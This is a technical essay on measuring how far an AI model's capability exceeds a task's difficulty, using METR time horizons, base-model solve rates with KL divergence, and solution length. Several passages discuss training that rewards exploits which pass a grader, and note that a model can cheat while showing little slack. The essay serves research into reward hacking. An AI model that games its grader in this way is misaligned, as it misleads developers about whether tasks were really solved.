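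*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The Information estimated that this task length, or horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

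If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its slack on a two-hour task is 4.3 doublings, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was −1.3. At the current pace, the best model gains about 3.3 doublings of slack a year on every task. Newer models can therefore have plenty of slack on a benchmark by the time researchers study cheating on it, even if it was near the limit of the best models when it appeared.

The earlier suite's tasks were too short to measure horizons of this length. None took longer than 30 hours, and from May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this affected Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings.

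Changing the suite also changes the horizons somewhat. When METR moved to a larger suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models, and the new figures generally lay within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). This somewhat supports comparing figures across suites, but the old intervals were wide.

The November results were much weaker on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a person takes eight hours to design a useful evaluation, GPT-6 Astra, with a 40-hour horizon, would have a slack of 2.3 doublings on that task, even though no model produced a useful design. Horizons also differ between domains, so the horizon used to calculate slack has to come from tasks of the same kind.

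### Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty

Even within METR's own software tasks, human time poorly predicts whether an agent will solve a particular task. METR examined GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. Its slack on these tasks was close to zero, from −0.4 to 0.6 doublings, so the curve predicts that it would solve each one about half the time. But GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

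Chance can't explain this. METR usually runs an agent six times on each task, and an agent with even odds on each run would get six identical results only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models and the whole suite. If the curve gave the right probability for every task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

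Errors in slack can be very large for single tasks. With a slope like Opus 4.6's, an agent needs about seven doublings of slack to succeed 95% of the time. A two-hour task that GPT-5 solves every time is therefore closer in difficulty, for GPT-5, to a task that takes people one minute. METR itself calls human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models".

A slack of 0 doublings is best read as describing the average task of that length. As with item response theory, comparing large groups of tasks is safer than comparing single tasks, as long as nothing else about the groups affects difficulty.

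Combining human time with item response theory can improve the difficulty estimate for a single task. Nguyen and Fithian's model gives each task its own difficulty and uses human time to predict it, without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. The estimate depends mostly on AI results when a task has many of them, and more on human time when it has few.

### Errors in the human times

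Timing a handful of people gives only a rough measure of a task's length. METR estimated the error by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of 3 (1.6 doublings) of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of 4 (2 doublings). So if a slack of 2 doublings is based on an expert's estimate, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0 to 4. Averaging the times of four successful attempts reduces the error to about 0.7 doublings.

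Random errors in the human times also raise the strongest models' horizons. Some tasks have very long recorded times only because of these errors, so a model that solves them appears to handle longer tasks than it really does. To estimate this effect, METR added noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR is very unsure of that figure because the extrapolation goes beyond its data. Capping all task lengths at eight hours, a cruder correction, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

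To test how much these problems affect the overall trend, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) later carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and doubling times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

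Much of the factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, may cancel when slack is calculated. If METR's people were all 2.3 times too slow, every task time and every horizon would be 2.3 times too long, and log₂(h/t) would stay the same. The cancellation fails when the horizon and the task time come from different groups of people. Anyone measuring slack on a new benchmark should therefore use task times from professionals like METR's, working under METR's conditions.

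Other errors affect some tasks more than others, so they don't cancel. METR ignores failed human attempts, so if only the most skilled people finish a hard task, its recorded time is too short. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28–47%, or about half a doubling. Failures are presumably more common on hard tasks, so the correction would lengthen their recorded times most. The times for easy tasks would barely change, so a model's slack on them would grow along with its horizon.

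METR may also have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. This is the one bias in the re-analysis that might change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it without more data from METR. It would compress the hard end of the scale. If a task would take the same person eight times as long as another task, but METR gave it to someone twice as fast, the recorded times would differ only by a factor of four, and the gap in slack would be 2 doublings instead of 3.

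### How much the choice of curve matters

Even with the human times and AI results fixed, the horizon depends on the curve that METR fits to them. Strong models occasionally fail very short tasks, which the logistic curve predicts will almost never happen. Each such failure counts heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallow. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

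METR showed that a model's 50% horizon can fall even when the model does better on some tasks and no worse on the rest. When METR edited Opus 4.6's results to turn every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

In the table, some alternative analyses of Opus 4.6 from the same note appear with the resulting change in its slack on every task.

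| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Change in slack, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | about 12 hours | – |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours | −0.4 |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | −0.7 |
| Tasks that METR has kept private only | 7 hours 11 minutes | −0.7 |

Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' estimated 50% horizons by up to 35%, or 0.6 doublings. Opus 4.6's horizon drops on private tasks almost entirely because it did especially well on a few public ones. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can move the estimate. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

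These changes are small next to the gap between an easy task and a hard one, but they matter when slack is near zero. On an eight-hour task, Opus 4.6 has a slack of 0.6 doublings under the standard fit and −0.2 with private tasks only. A researcher sorting tasks by whether they have slack would classify this one differently depending on the analysis. Comparing tasks several doublings apart is safer.

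One could instead measure slack from the 80% horizon, because a model that fails half the time arguably lacks the capacity for a task. For Opus 4.6, this would subtract 3.4 doublings from every slack figure. But the 80% horizon is much less certain than the 50% horizon. METR (2026) explains that its curve has too few parameters to fit the two ends separately, so a model that gets better at long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

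Sources disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons are too long or too short. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. In METR's March note, alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. The 50% horizon is a better reference point until someone reconciles these results.

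### Why 1,000 one-hour problems are not a 1,000-hour task

A person might need 1,000 hours to solve 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems. An agent with a two-hour horizon can work through them one at a time, with a slack of 1 on each. Using the total time instead would give a slack of log₂(2/1,000), or about −9, and make the task look hopeless. METR therefore counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. It reserves long times for coherent work that nobody could trivially split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

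Difficulty also depends on the scoring rule. With a slope of 0.41, a slack of 1 means a 60% chance of solving each problem, so the agent would solve about 600 of the 1,000. If the reward requires solving all of them, the agent has almost no chance of earning it, and neither the one-hour figure nor the 1,000-hour figure reflects the reliability needed.

Real projects often fall between a single task and a list of separate ones. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that people can't usefully divide the debugging of one failing test, but can divide a month of software work quite well. She suspects that most very long projects are largely collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this will fully work,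 because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

Horizons are now about a working week, so this has become a practical problem for measuring slack. If a project is easy to divide, the time one person would need overstates what it requires of a group of agents, and log₂(h/t) understates their slack. Cotra mentions a colleague's proposal to use the calendar time that a large team would need instead. By that measure, a project that takes one person four weeks but a team one week would have a quarter of the requirement, so a system with the same horizon would have two more doublings of slack.

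## Base-model solve rate as the measure of difficulty

The base solve rate p is the chance that a model succeeds at a task in a single attempt before a given reinforcement learning run. It measures how hard the task is for that particular model, whereas human completion time is the same for every model. Developers already collect solve rates to choose training tasks. The rate also determines how far training must move the model for it to succeed, so the change a task requires can be expressed in the same unit as the change training can produce.

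### Estimating the solve rate

To estimate p, a researcher runs the base model on the task n times, counts the c successes and divides c by n. Papers often report pass@k instead, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A task with p = 1/64 has a pass@64 of about 64%.

Putting the estimate c/n into this formula gives answers that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. The paper's unbiased estimator instead asks how often k attempts drawn from the n recorded ones would all be failures:

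pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in eight attempts, the simple formula puts pass@4 at 41%. The unbiased one gives 50%, because a random half of the eight attempts contains the success half the time.

Both versions need independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using n to count the test cases for a single program. A program that passes nine of its ten tests is still one failed attempt.

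Measuring slack also requires a solve rate for each task, which a benchmark average doesn't supply. An average pass@1 of 50% could mean that the model solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

### From a solve rate to a requirement

On this scale, a task's requirement is −ln p, where p is the base model's solve rate. It is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The model needs 1/p attempts on average to get its first success, and the requirement is the natural logarithm of that number. Halving p adds 0.69 nats. If a task consists of independent steps that must all succeed, their solve rates multiply, so their requirements add.

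*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a link to pass@k:

−ln p = (1 − pass@1) + (1 − pass@2)/2 + (1 − pass@3)/3 + …

The requirement is therefore a weighted sum of the chances that the model still hasn't solved a task after one, two, three attempts and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes only the first term. The paper's method includes more of the later terms, which shifts training towards tasks that the model rarely solves.

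For hard tasks, −ln p is almost the same as the log odds of failure. At p = 1/64, the two are 4.16 and 4.14. They differ more on easy tasks. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the log odds of failure by 2.4 logits but lowers −ln p by less than 0.1 nats, so −ln p hardly distinguishes between easy tasks.

### What success costs in KL divergence

To measure the KL divergence D of a trained model from its base, a researcher samples outputs from the trained model and computes each output's probability under both models. D is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's.

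Sampling from the base model repeatedly and keeping only the successes is called conditioning on success, and it defines a policy that always succeeds. If the base model succeeds with probability p, each successful output becomes 1/p times as likely under the new policy. The logarithm of that ratio is −ln p for every output of the new policy, so D is exactly −ln p. For example, when p = 1/64, each success becomes 64 times as likely and D is 4.16 nats.

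No other policy that always succeeds is closer to the base model. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper about storing scanned text, gives a short proof. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) apply the same result to reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor*. They prove that, under idealised conditions, training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy nearest the base model among the always-successful policies that the model can represent.

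Most trained models succeed at some rate q below 100%. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence into parts that cover this case:

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q·D₊ + (1 − q)·D₋.

The first two terms depend only on how often each model succeeds. D₊ measures how far training has changed the mix of successful outputs, and D₋ does the same for failed ones. Neither can be negative, so the total for a policy with success rate q is at least the sum of the first two terms. The total equals that sum if the policy succeeds more often than the base model but keeps the same proportions among successful outputs and among failed ones.

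| Base solve rate p | Average attempts to first success | Requirement −ln p, in nats | Minimum KL to reach q = 0.9, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| 1/64 | 64 | 4.16 | 3.42 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.89 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 12.1 |

### Slack as the remainder

Subtracting the minimum from the measured divergence gives slack in nats:

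slack = D − q ln(q/p) − (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The decomposition is standard, but "slack" is not an established name for the remainder. When q = 1, the formula reduces to D + ln p.

Suppose the base model solves a task once in 64 attempts, the trained model solves it 90% of the time, and the measured divergence on that task is 20 nats. The minimum divergence is 0.9 × ln(57.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1016) = 3.42 nats, so the slack is 16.58 nats. Using D + ln p would give 15.84 nats, because that formula assumes the trained model always solves the task.

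On this scale, zero slack means that training changed the model no more than its success rate required, whereas on the earlier scales it meant even odds of success. If the base model already solves a task 90% of the time and training doesn't change it, its slack is 0 nats here but 2.2 logits under the one-parameter model. Slack in nats measures surplus optimization, which can be small even when the model's ability exceeds the task's difficulty.

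At most 16.58 nats of the divergence could have gone into favouring exploits over other ways of passing, but this limit is very loose. The formula for D gives 0.9 × ln(1/s) nats as the divergence needed to make exploits account for every success, where s is their share of the base model's successes. So 16.58 nats would be enough even if exploits produced only one in 100 million of the base model's successes.

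But the same amount could have come from changes in style. If the trained model opens every answer with a phrase that the base model uses once in a thousand answers, that habit alone adds 6.9 nats. Over a 2,000-token answer, an average shift of 0.008 nats per token adds up to 16 nats, and a reader might not notice any difference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some changes to a policy raise its KL divergence without affecting any reward, while very small, well-targeted changes can alter its behaviour substantially.

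Low slack doesn't show that a model is honest either. If half of the base model's successes are exploits, conditioning on success makes exploits and honest solutions more common by the same factor, so the resulting model has zero slack and cheats half the time. To find how much optimization an honest success requires, a researcher has to read the base model's successes and count only the honest ones when calculating p.

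The decomposition can help a researcher decide which outputs to examine. An exploit that passes the grader counts as a success, so a preference for exploits shows up in D₊, while changes to failed answers show up in D₋. If D₊ is large, the researcher still has to read the outputs to learn whether the model has changed its methods or just its phrasing.

### From best-of-n sampling to newer uses of KL

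Researchers measured optimization in nats before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became common. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring program keeps the best. If no two scores tie, the divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

A pass-or-fail check produces many ties, which lowers the KL divergence from the base model. With p = 1/64, a model needs 147 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula that assumes no ties gives 4.0 nats, but picking at random among the passing answers gives exactly the minimum of 3.42 nats, because it changes only how often the output passes.

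Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to study what happens when a model optimizes against an imperfect judge. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters and labelled the data for training smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized language models against the proxies. As the divergence grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √D, the curves followed

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
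- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimization makes the answers worse.

They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimization, so they warn against using KL to compare methods. A model trained by reinforcement learning can therefore show more slack in nats than a best-of-n system without having exploited its judge any more. They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at nearly the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and that the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Over-optimization in this setting depended on how far the policy had moved and hardly at all on its initial ability, though they compared only two sizes.

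*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula for these curves also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also accounted for the amount of preference data. In their law, the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds about ln M, further divergence does not increase true reward and risks over-optimization. Ten times as much data raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats. The law explained 97–99% of the variation in their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

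These curves describe learned judges that give graded scores. They don't show how many nats of optimization are safe when a program checks the model's answers, so a peak in Gao and colleagues' plots doesn't establish a limit for coding tasks.

Much of the recent interest in KL under pass-or-fail rewards concerns forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model's divergence on a new task predicts how much it loses on older ones, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image task and 71% in language models. They measured the divergence in the other direction, averaging over the base model's outputs. That version can't define a requirement, because it is infinite for any policy that never fails. Still, the result suggests that surplus nats can do harm even when they don't go into exploits.

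Some developers limit the divergence D by maximising the success rate minus a penalty, βD. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that the ideal result has log odds of success exactly 1/β higher than the base model's. Going from p = 1/64 to q = 0.9 corresponds to a β of about 0.16. In the ideal result, D₊ and D₋ are both zero and so is the slack, which means that a large slack partly reflects a weak or missing penalty. Many current training runs use no penalty.

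### Choosing training tasks by solve rate

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the rewards don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a run on a task far beyond the base model in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps and the model learned nothing.

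A group of eight attempts at a task with p = 1/4 gives mixed results 90% of the time. At p = 1/64 this falls to 12%, and at p = 1/1,000 to 0.8%. Developers therefore measure solve rates first and filter out tasks that would waste computation.

This explains why they avoid the extremes, but there is a stronger case for training at the edge of competence, on tasks that the model rarely solves. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with eight attempts per problem, and in some runs updated it only on problems with a particular number of successes. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, with larger declines at higher success rates.

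A model may still be able to solve a problem that it failed in all eight attempts. A problem with a solve rate of 1/64 produces that result 88% of the time, so the problems with no successes include many that the model would solve within 64 tries. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from eight wrong answers to a problem, but Chen and colleagues used a fixed penalty for wrong answers, which made the sampled errors less likely and shifted probability to other responses.

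Training on harder tasks doesn't improve every measure. Chen and colleagues' full method, which concentrates updates on rarely solved problems, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. But GRPO did slightly better on a single attempt, at 10.8% against 9.9%. A developer who cares about the first answer therefore has less reason to focus training on rarely solved problems than one who wants the model to solve new problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which also gives rarely solved tasks more weight, reports gains of up to twentyfold over GRPO in how efficiently a model uses repeated attempts.

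Filtering by solve rate narrows the range of requirements in the training data, at least at the start. Moving from tasks solved once in 64 tries to tasks solved once in four lowers the requirement by 2.8 nats, but whether it also reduces hacking has to be tested separately. The current model's solve rate then rises during training while the base model's stays fixed, so a task chosen because it was hard can be easy for most of a long run. In Chen and colleagues' standard run, problems solved in at least seven of eight tries grew from 16% to 64% of the training weight over twenty passes through the data.

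### Whether training can solve what the base model almost never solves

As the base model's solve rate p approaches zero, the requirement grows without limit. Whether this matters in practice depends on whether reinforcement learning ever succeeds on tasks with p near zero, which researchers have disputed since 2025.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) opened the debate with the finding that models trained with reinforcement learning solve more problems than their base models on one attempt, but fewer when both get hundreds of attempts. On this view, reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more reliable and adds few new ones. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to problems the base model solves so rarely that small groups of attempts include no success. Training then has nothing to reinforce,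 and the rare solutions can disappear.

Chen and colleagues reply that a model can make real gains even as its pass@256 score falls. They found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. More problems went from solvable to unsolvable, so the total number solved still fell.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against large gains. It compares 20 released models with the models they started from. Yang counted the score each trained model gained on problems its base model had answered wrongly in all eight attempts, then subtracted the score the base model gained on problems the trained model had answered wrongly in all eight. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also examined 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem.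 The base model solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts. Another 22 did not recur when Yang regenerated the answers, and nine differed only in the form of the answer, which left three cases.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Yang's net figure would be small even if many problems became solvable and many others stopped being solvable, as Chen and colleagues found. His follow-up checks also show that most apparent gains were due to chance, but they cover models that had already learned long-form reasoning before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues started from a model with less of that training.

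Failing 256 times also doesn't mean that p is zero. If p = 1/1,000, there is a 77% chance that all 256 attempts fail, and a 23% chance that the next 256 include at least one success without any training. Some of the problems that "became solvable" probably did so by luck. The experiment that trained only on problems without successes is better evidence, because it raised the score on a whole benchmark.

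Training can also make a hard problem solvable indirectly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) trained models on single steps, after which they could solve some problems combining several steps that they couldn't solve before. For example, a model that gets each of ten independent steps right 60% of the time solves the whole problem 0.6% of the time, a requirement of 5.1 nats. Raising the success rate on each step to 90% lifts the solve rate to 35%, even if the model never solves the whole problem during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can take a model past the limits of its base model.

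The KL bound doesn't rule out such gains. Raising a task's solve rate from one in a million to 90% requires at least 12.1 nats, well within the 20 nats of the earlier example. The obstacle is finding a success to reinforce, which would take a million attempts on average. So −ln p is a good guide to how hard a task is to learn by direct trial and error, but it can greatly overstate the difficulty when easier tasks teach the necessary steps.

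### Where the solve rate misleads

If no attempt succeeds, the estimate of p is 0 and the estimated requirement is infinite, but the data support only a lower limit on the requirement. After 256 failures, p is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, so the requirement is at least 4.5 nats. A prior gives a finite estimate, as it does in item response theory. Chen and colleagues use a prior that treats every value of p as equally likely. With no successes, the resulting estimate mostly reflects the number of attempts. No successes in eight attempts gives an average p of 1/10, or 2.3 nats, and none in 256 gives 1/258, or 5.6 nats.

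A single success is nearly as uninformative. One success in 64 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with requirements from 2.5 to 7.8 nats. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows how misleading a small sample can be. A model failed 3,795 problems in all eight initial attempts, but solved about 65% of them at least once during training. Training both improved the model and gave it many more attempts, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of learning from that of the extra attempts.

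Lucky guesses limit how large the requirement can be. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses at random has p = 1/1,000 on even the hardest problem, and its requirement can't exceed 6.9 nats. Given 1,024 attempts, it would have a 64% chance of guessing the right answer at least once. For a four-option question, the limit is 1.4 nats. Programs and proofs are much harder to guess, so tasks with equal solve rates can make very different demands. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) shows that training may also reinforce flawed reasoning that sometimes reaches the right answer.

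The solve rate also depends on how the researcher runs the model. Yang selected problems on which trained models outperformed their base models within 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the base models' success rate rose from 44% to 80% with a limit of 64,000 tokens, above the trained models' 68% at 4,000. Chen and colleagues found that accepting a correct answer in any marked box in the response raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. A model can therefore appear to face a large requirement because it ran out of tokens or put its answer in the wrong place.

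Evidence on the wording of the opening is weaker. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a base model failed eight problems in all 128 attempts. It succeeded twice when the researchers made it begin with "Alright", and three times when they made it begin with "Alright, I". But they had selected problems with no base successes, so a few successes on a second try could be due to chance. In agentic tasks, the scaffold can change p too, because it determines what the model can do. The values of p, q and D used to calculate slack need to come from runs with the same prompt, scaffold and token limit.

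The choice of base model may matter most. All of Yang's base models had already learned to reason at length by training on other models' solutions. Suppose a model solved a task once in 1,000 attempts before this kind of training and half the time after it. The task would require 6.9 nats from the first starting point and 0.7 from the second. The divergence also changes with the starting point, and KL divergences from successive stages of training don't generally add up. Slack in nats can therefore be compared between tasks only when it is measured from the same base model, and even then an unusually low requirement may just mean that the base model was already trained on similar tasks. Averaging success over many models would reduce this dependence, but the average would no longer measure how far training has to move any one model.

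## Solution length as the measure of difficulty

Solution length is the easiest of the four scales to use, because a researcher with one correct solution can count its lines or steps without running a base model, timing experts or collecting results from many agents. Length also corresponds to a limit developers already set, the number of tokens or actions a model may use. However, "length" can mean several things, and most of them depend on who wrote the solution as well as on the task.

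### Which length, and whose

| Kind of length | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Characters in the reference answer | the task |
| Lines in a code patch | mostly whoever wrote the patch |
| Reasoning steps | the task, and how finely the writer divides the argument |
| Tokens generated | the solver working on the task |
| Actions taken | the solver and its scaffold |
| Shortest program that solves the task | the task, apart from the choice of programming language |

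Answer length is a property of the task, but it can be unrelated to the task's difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, gives the example of 6/3 and 1252/626, which both have the answer 2 although the second is harder to work out.

The length of a patch depends on the developer who wrote it as well as on the task. One developer might fix a bug in five lines and another in fifty, but a benchmark usually stores only one official patch for each bug, which hides this variation. Token counts are even less stable, since they can differ thirtyfold between one model's runs on the same repair.

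The length of the shortest program comes closest to being a property of the task alone. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, explains that changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the program has to produce. However, no algorithm can calculate this length in general.

### Every step is a chance to fail

One reason to expect longer tasks to be harder is that they offer more opportunities for a fatal mistake. If an agent fails each step with probability f, independently of the others, and can't recover, it completes n steps with probability

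P = (1 − f)ⁿ.

An agent with a 1% chance of failing at each step completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task half the time, and a 100-step task 37% of the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so the agent completes a 200-step task 13% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to METR's data. He measured length in the minutes a human needs rather than in steps, which makes the 50% time horizon the agent's half-life. The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work may not manage two days' work, since a 50% chance of completing one day's work implies a 25% chance of completing two.

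If each step fails independently with the same probability f, solution length measures the same difficulty as the base solve rate, but in different units. This is because each step adds −ln(1 − f) nats to the requirement, or about 0.01 nats at a 1% failure rate. A researcher could then count steps instead of running the model thousands of times.

A constant failure rate fits the data well in some settings. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success at increasing numbers of steps in 36 combinations of model and task, and a constant failure rate was the best of three fits in 28 of them. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. But the rate of decline depended on the type of task almost as much as on the model, so a hundred steps of one type can be easier than ten of another. Comparing different types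 of task by step count therefore requires a separate failure rate for each.

The fit to METR's tasks is worse. A constant rate implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts it at a quarter to a sixth. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in favour of a curve with one more parameter:

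P = exp(−ln 2 · (t/h)ᵏ).

Here t is the task's human time and h is the 50% horizon. Setting k = 1 gives the constant rate, and a lower k means the failure rate falls as t grows. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on tasks four times as long as its horizon, compared with 6% under the constant rate. On tasks a tenth as long as its horizon, it succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 93% under the constant rate.

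### Does a step stay equally hard in a longer task?

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, because the short and long tasks are different tasks. Suppose agents fail 1% of steps on half the tasks and 10% on the other half. Average success is 63% at 10 steps and 18% at 100. The failure rate never changes within any task, but it seems to drop from 4.6% per step over the first ten steps to 1.4% over the next ninety because the hard tasks contribute almost no successes at 100 steps. Ord's original model could therefore still be right about each individual task, a possibility he had raised in a footnote.

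Zhao also tested directly whether steps stay equally hard when a task gets longer. Qwen3-8B computed a chain of numbers, each from the one before, using coefficients from two lists. Some versions stopped after 24 numbers and others continued to 48, with the first 24 steps identical. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there and in 72% when it continued. The effect appeared in all four experiments, and a second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger effect at longer lengths.

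Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model the correct 24th number and presented the second half as a new task, its failure rate returned to the level of a short task. The experiment tested two small models on one artificial task, so the effect may differ in size for agents. Still, the result shows that compounding the failure rates of short tasks can overstate a model's chance of success on a long one.

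### Recovery and uneven steps

The formula for P also assumes that any mistake makes the agent fail the task. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, the same as for a ten-step task without repairs. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by an older and a newer model and found that the newer one adapted to its mistakes much better. Ord suggests that recovery might also explain why people do relatively well on long tasks. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. A constant failure rate would give only 0.4% at 12 hours. But a mixture of people with different abilities could produce the same pattern.

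Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a proof has nine routine steps that a model gets right 99.9% of the time and one key idea that it finds 5% of the time. The model completes the proof 5% of the time. Adding ten more routine steps doubles the length but only lowers the success rate to 4.9%, whereas the constant-rate model would square the original rate and predict 0.25%. Length is therefore a better measure for repetitive work than for tasks that depend on a single insight.

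### Length as the size of a search

Length may also matter because a solver has to find the solution. A solution written in L bits is one of 2ᴸ possible strings, so trying them all takes up to about a thousand attempts for 10 bits and a million for 20. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) points out that this brute-force method eventually solves any task with a checker, in time that grows exponentially with the length of the solution. A solver that guesses at random succeeds with probability p = 2⁻ᴸ, so each bit adds 0.69 nats to the requirement.

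A solver doesn't have to write the solution out bit by bit, though. It can find a short program that generates the solution, as long as the program doesn't take too long to run. Levin, in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat’s Theorem*, describes a measure that combines the two costs:

Kt = min (ℓ + log₂ T).

The minimum is over all programs that produce the solution, ℓ is a program's length in bits, and T is the time needed to run it and check the result. The formula comes from a search through all programs at once. As Hutter explains, the search gives each program a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. A program that needs T steps therefore finishes after about 2^ℓ × T steps in total, whose base-2 logarithm is ℓ + log₂ T.

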